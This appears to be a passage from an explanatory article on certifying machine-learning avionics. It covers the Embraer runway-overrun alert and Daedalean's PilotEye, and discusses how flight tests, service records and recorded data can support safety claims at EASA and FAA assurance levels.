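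ANAC describes the alert as "AI – Level 1". EASA's AI levels describe how a system shares work with people and are separate from assurance levels. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system cooperates with them under their oversight, and a Level 3 system can operate with little or no human intervention. A system that only gives advice could still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause an accident. ANAC and Donald do not give the Embraer system's assurance level, but if EASA followed its own guidance, any learned component was at assurance level C or below.

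### Why these were easier cases

Engineers know other ways to do both functions' calculations. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention the slower algorithm for the cruise-altitude adviser. ANAC similarly says Embraer chose networks because they calculate quickly and accurately while using little memory and processing power.

The physics of stopping shows why this matters. If an aircraft brakes at a constant rate $b$ from a ground speed $v$, it needs a distance of

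$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

An aircraft travelling at 70 metres per second and braking at 2 m/s² needs 1,225 metres to stop. With a tailwind that adds 5 metres per second and a wet runway that reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², it needs 1,875 metres. If 1,800 metres of runway remain, the aircraft stops in time only in the first case. A real system has to consider much more, including the part of the landing before touchdown, but its inputs are still measured quantities with known effects.

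Developers can therefore run a slower, more accurate calculation on the ground for any number of combinations of speed, wind and braking, and compare the network's output with the results. This is similar to checking a network against the ACAS Xu table, and it has the same limits. If the runway is more slippery than the crew has been told, a network that reproduces the calculation perfectly may still give no warning.

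The announcements don't describe how Embraer verified its networks, so it is only a guess that the company worked this way. But approving a network that approximates a known formula would be weak evidence that regulators are ready to accept one that interprets camera images.

### The harder case of traffic detection

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has been seeking approval for a network of that harder kind. Its PilotEye system, originally a joint product with the avionics maker Avidyne, looks for other aircraft and for hazards such as birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that Daedalean wanted level C approval from the FAA and EASA for PilotEye and a helicopter version. The regulators had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and the company expected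 certification by the end of the year.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also says PilotEye is undergoing certification by both regulators. The aerospace company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs and said that work on civil aviation would continue. It is unclear whether either regulator has since approved the system.

Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel described by Evans about a similar project, in which engineers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a visual detection system. If a developer flew that many again as a test and the system detected the other aircraft every time, the result would support a claim of at most one miss in about 5,700 encounters, provided the encounters were independent. If a pilot needed the system once in ten flight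 hours, that would mean at most one dangerous miss in about 57,000 hours, which falls short of the one in 100,000 required at level C.

So a very large flight-test programme could come within a factor of two of the level C figure, at least for a failure of this kind. It would still provide little evidence about haze, hills or aircraft types missing from the test.

Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, limits how much of its aircraft depends on such evidence. Its engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the same panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. He considered it hard but manageable to prove that the training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. In one demonstration the aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway,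 which is encouraging for the design but is only a single success as statistical evidence.

### What a service record can reveal

None of the accounts of these aviation systems includes in-service performance figures. The Embraer alert has only just become available to European operators. Even when data arrive, they will reveal some kinds of failure much sooner than others.

A hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, each making eight landings a day, would make 292,000 landings a year. A false alert can happen on almost any landing, and the crew will notice it, so a year without one would support a claim of at most one false alert in about 97,000 landings.

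The system can miss a warning only when an aircraft really is about to overrun the runway. If that happens on one landing in 100,000, the fleet would have about three such landings a year. To show that the system misses at most 1% of them, the operators would need 300 without a miss, which would take about a century. A good service record in the early years would therefore mostly show that the system gives few nuisance alerts.

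Recorded data could speed this up. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants AI systems to record data so that applicants can monitor safety continuously and investigators can examine accidents. For an overrun alert, engineers could test the prediction on every landing, including the great majority that were never in danger, by comparing the predicted stopping point with the actual one and allowing for how hard the pilot braked. If the system regularly predicted a stopping point 200 metres short of the actual one, they would notice long before it missed a necessary warning. This works less well for traffic detection, because an aircraft that neither the pilot nor the system saw may not appear in the data unless another sensor recorded it.

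Systems in service also encounter conditions that are difficult to reproduce in a test. EASA tells authorities to ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the input data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Even if the network is frozen, its operating conditions can change, for instance when an airline starts flying to airports with shorter or wetter runways.

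Pilots may change their behaviour too. EASA warns that people can trust a system's outputs too much or too little. A crew may hesitate over a real alert after several false ones, or take less care over its own landing calculation once it has come to rely on the alert. Tests of the network alone cannot show either effect, and simulator trials can show them only in part, because such habits take months of ordinary flying to form.

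The drawback is that a regulator has to approve the system before any of this evidence exists. The FAA deals with this by starting where mistakes do the least harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that its roadmap treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as ways to gain early experience, and advisory functions at level D as a suitable first step. This is sensible, but experience with an altitude adviser transfers poorly to a camera system.

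Updates cause a similar problem, because a service record covers only the version that was in service. Durand hopes developers will be able to improve trained models periodically without full recertification. Under EASA's guidance, even a change of onboard computer requires an analysis of which assurance objectives developers must reassess.
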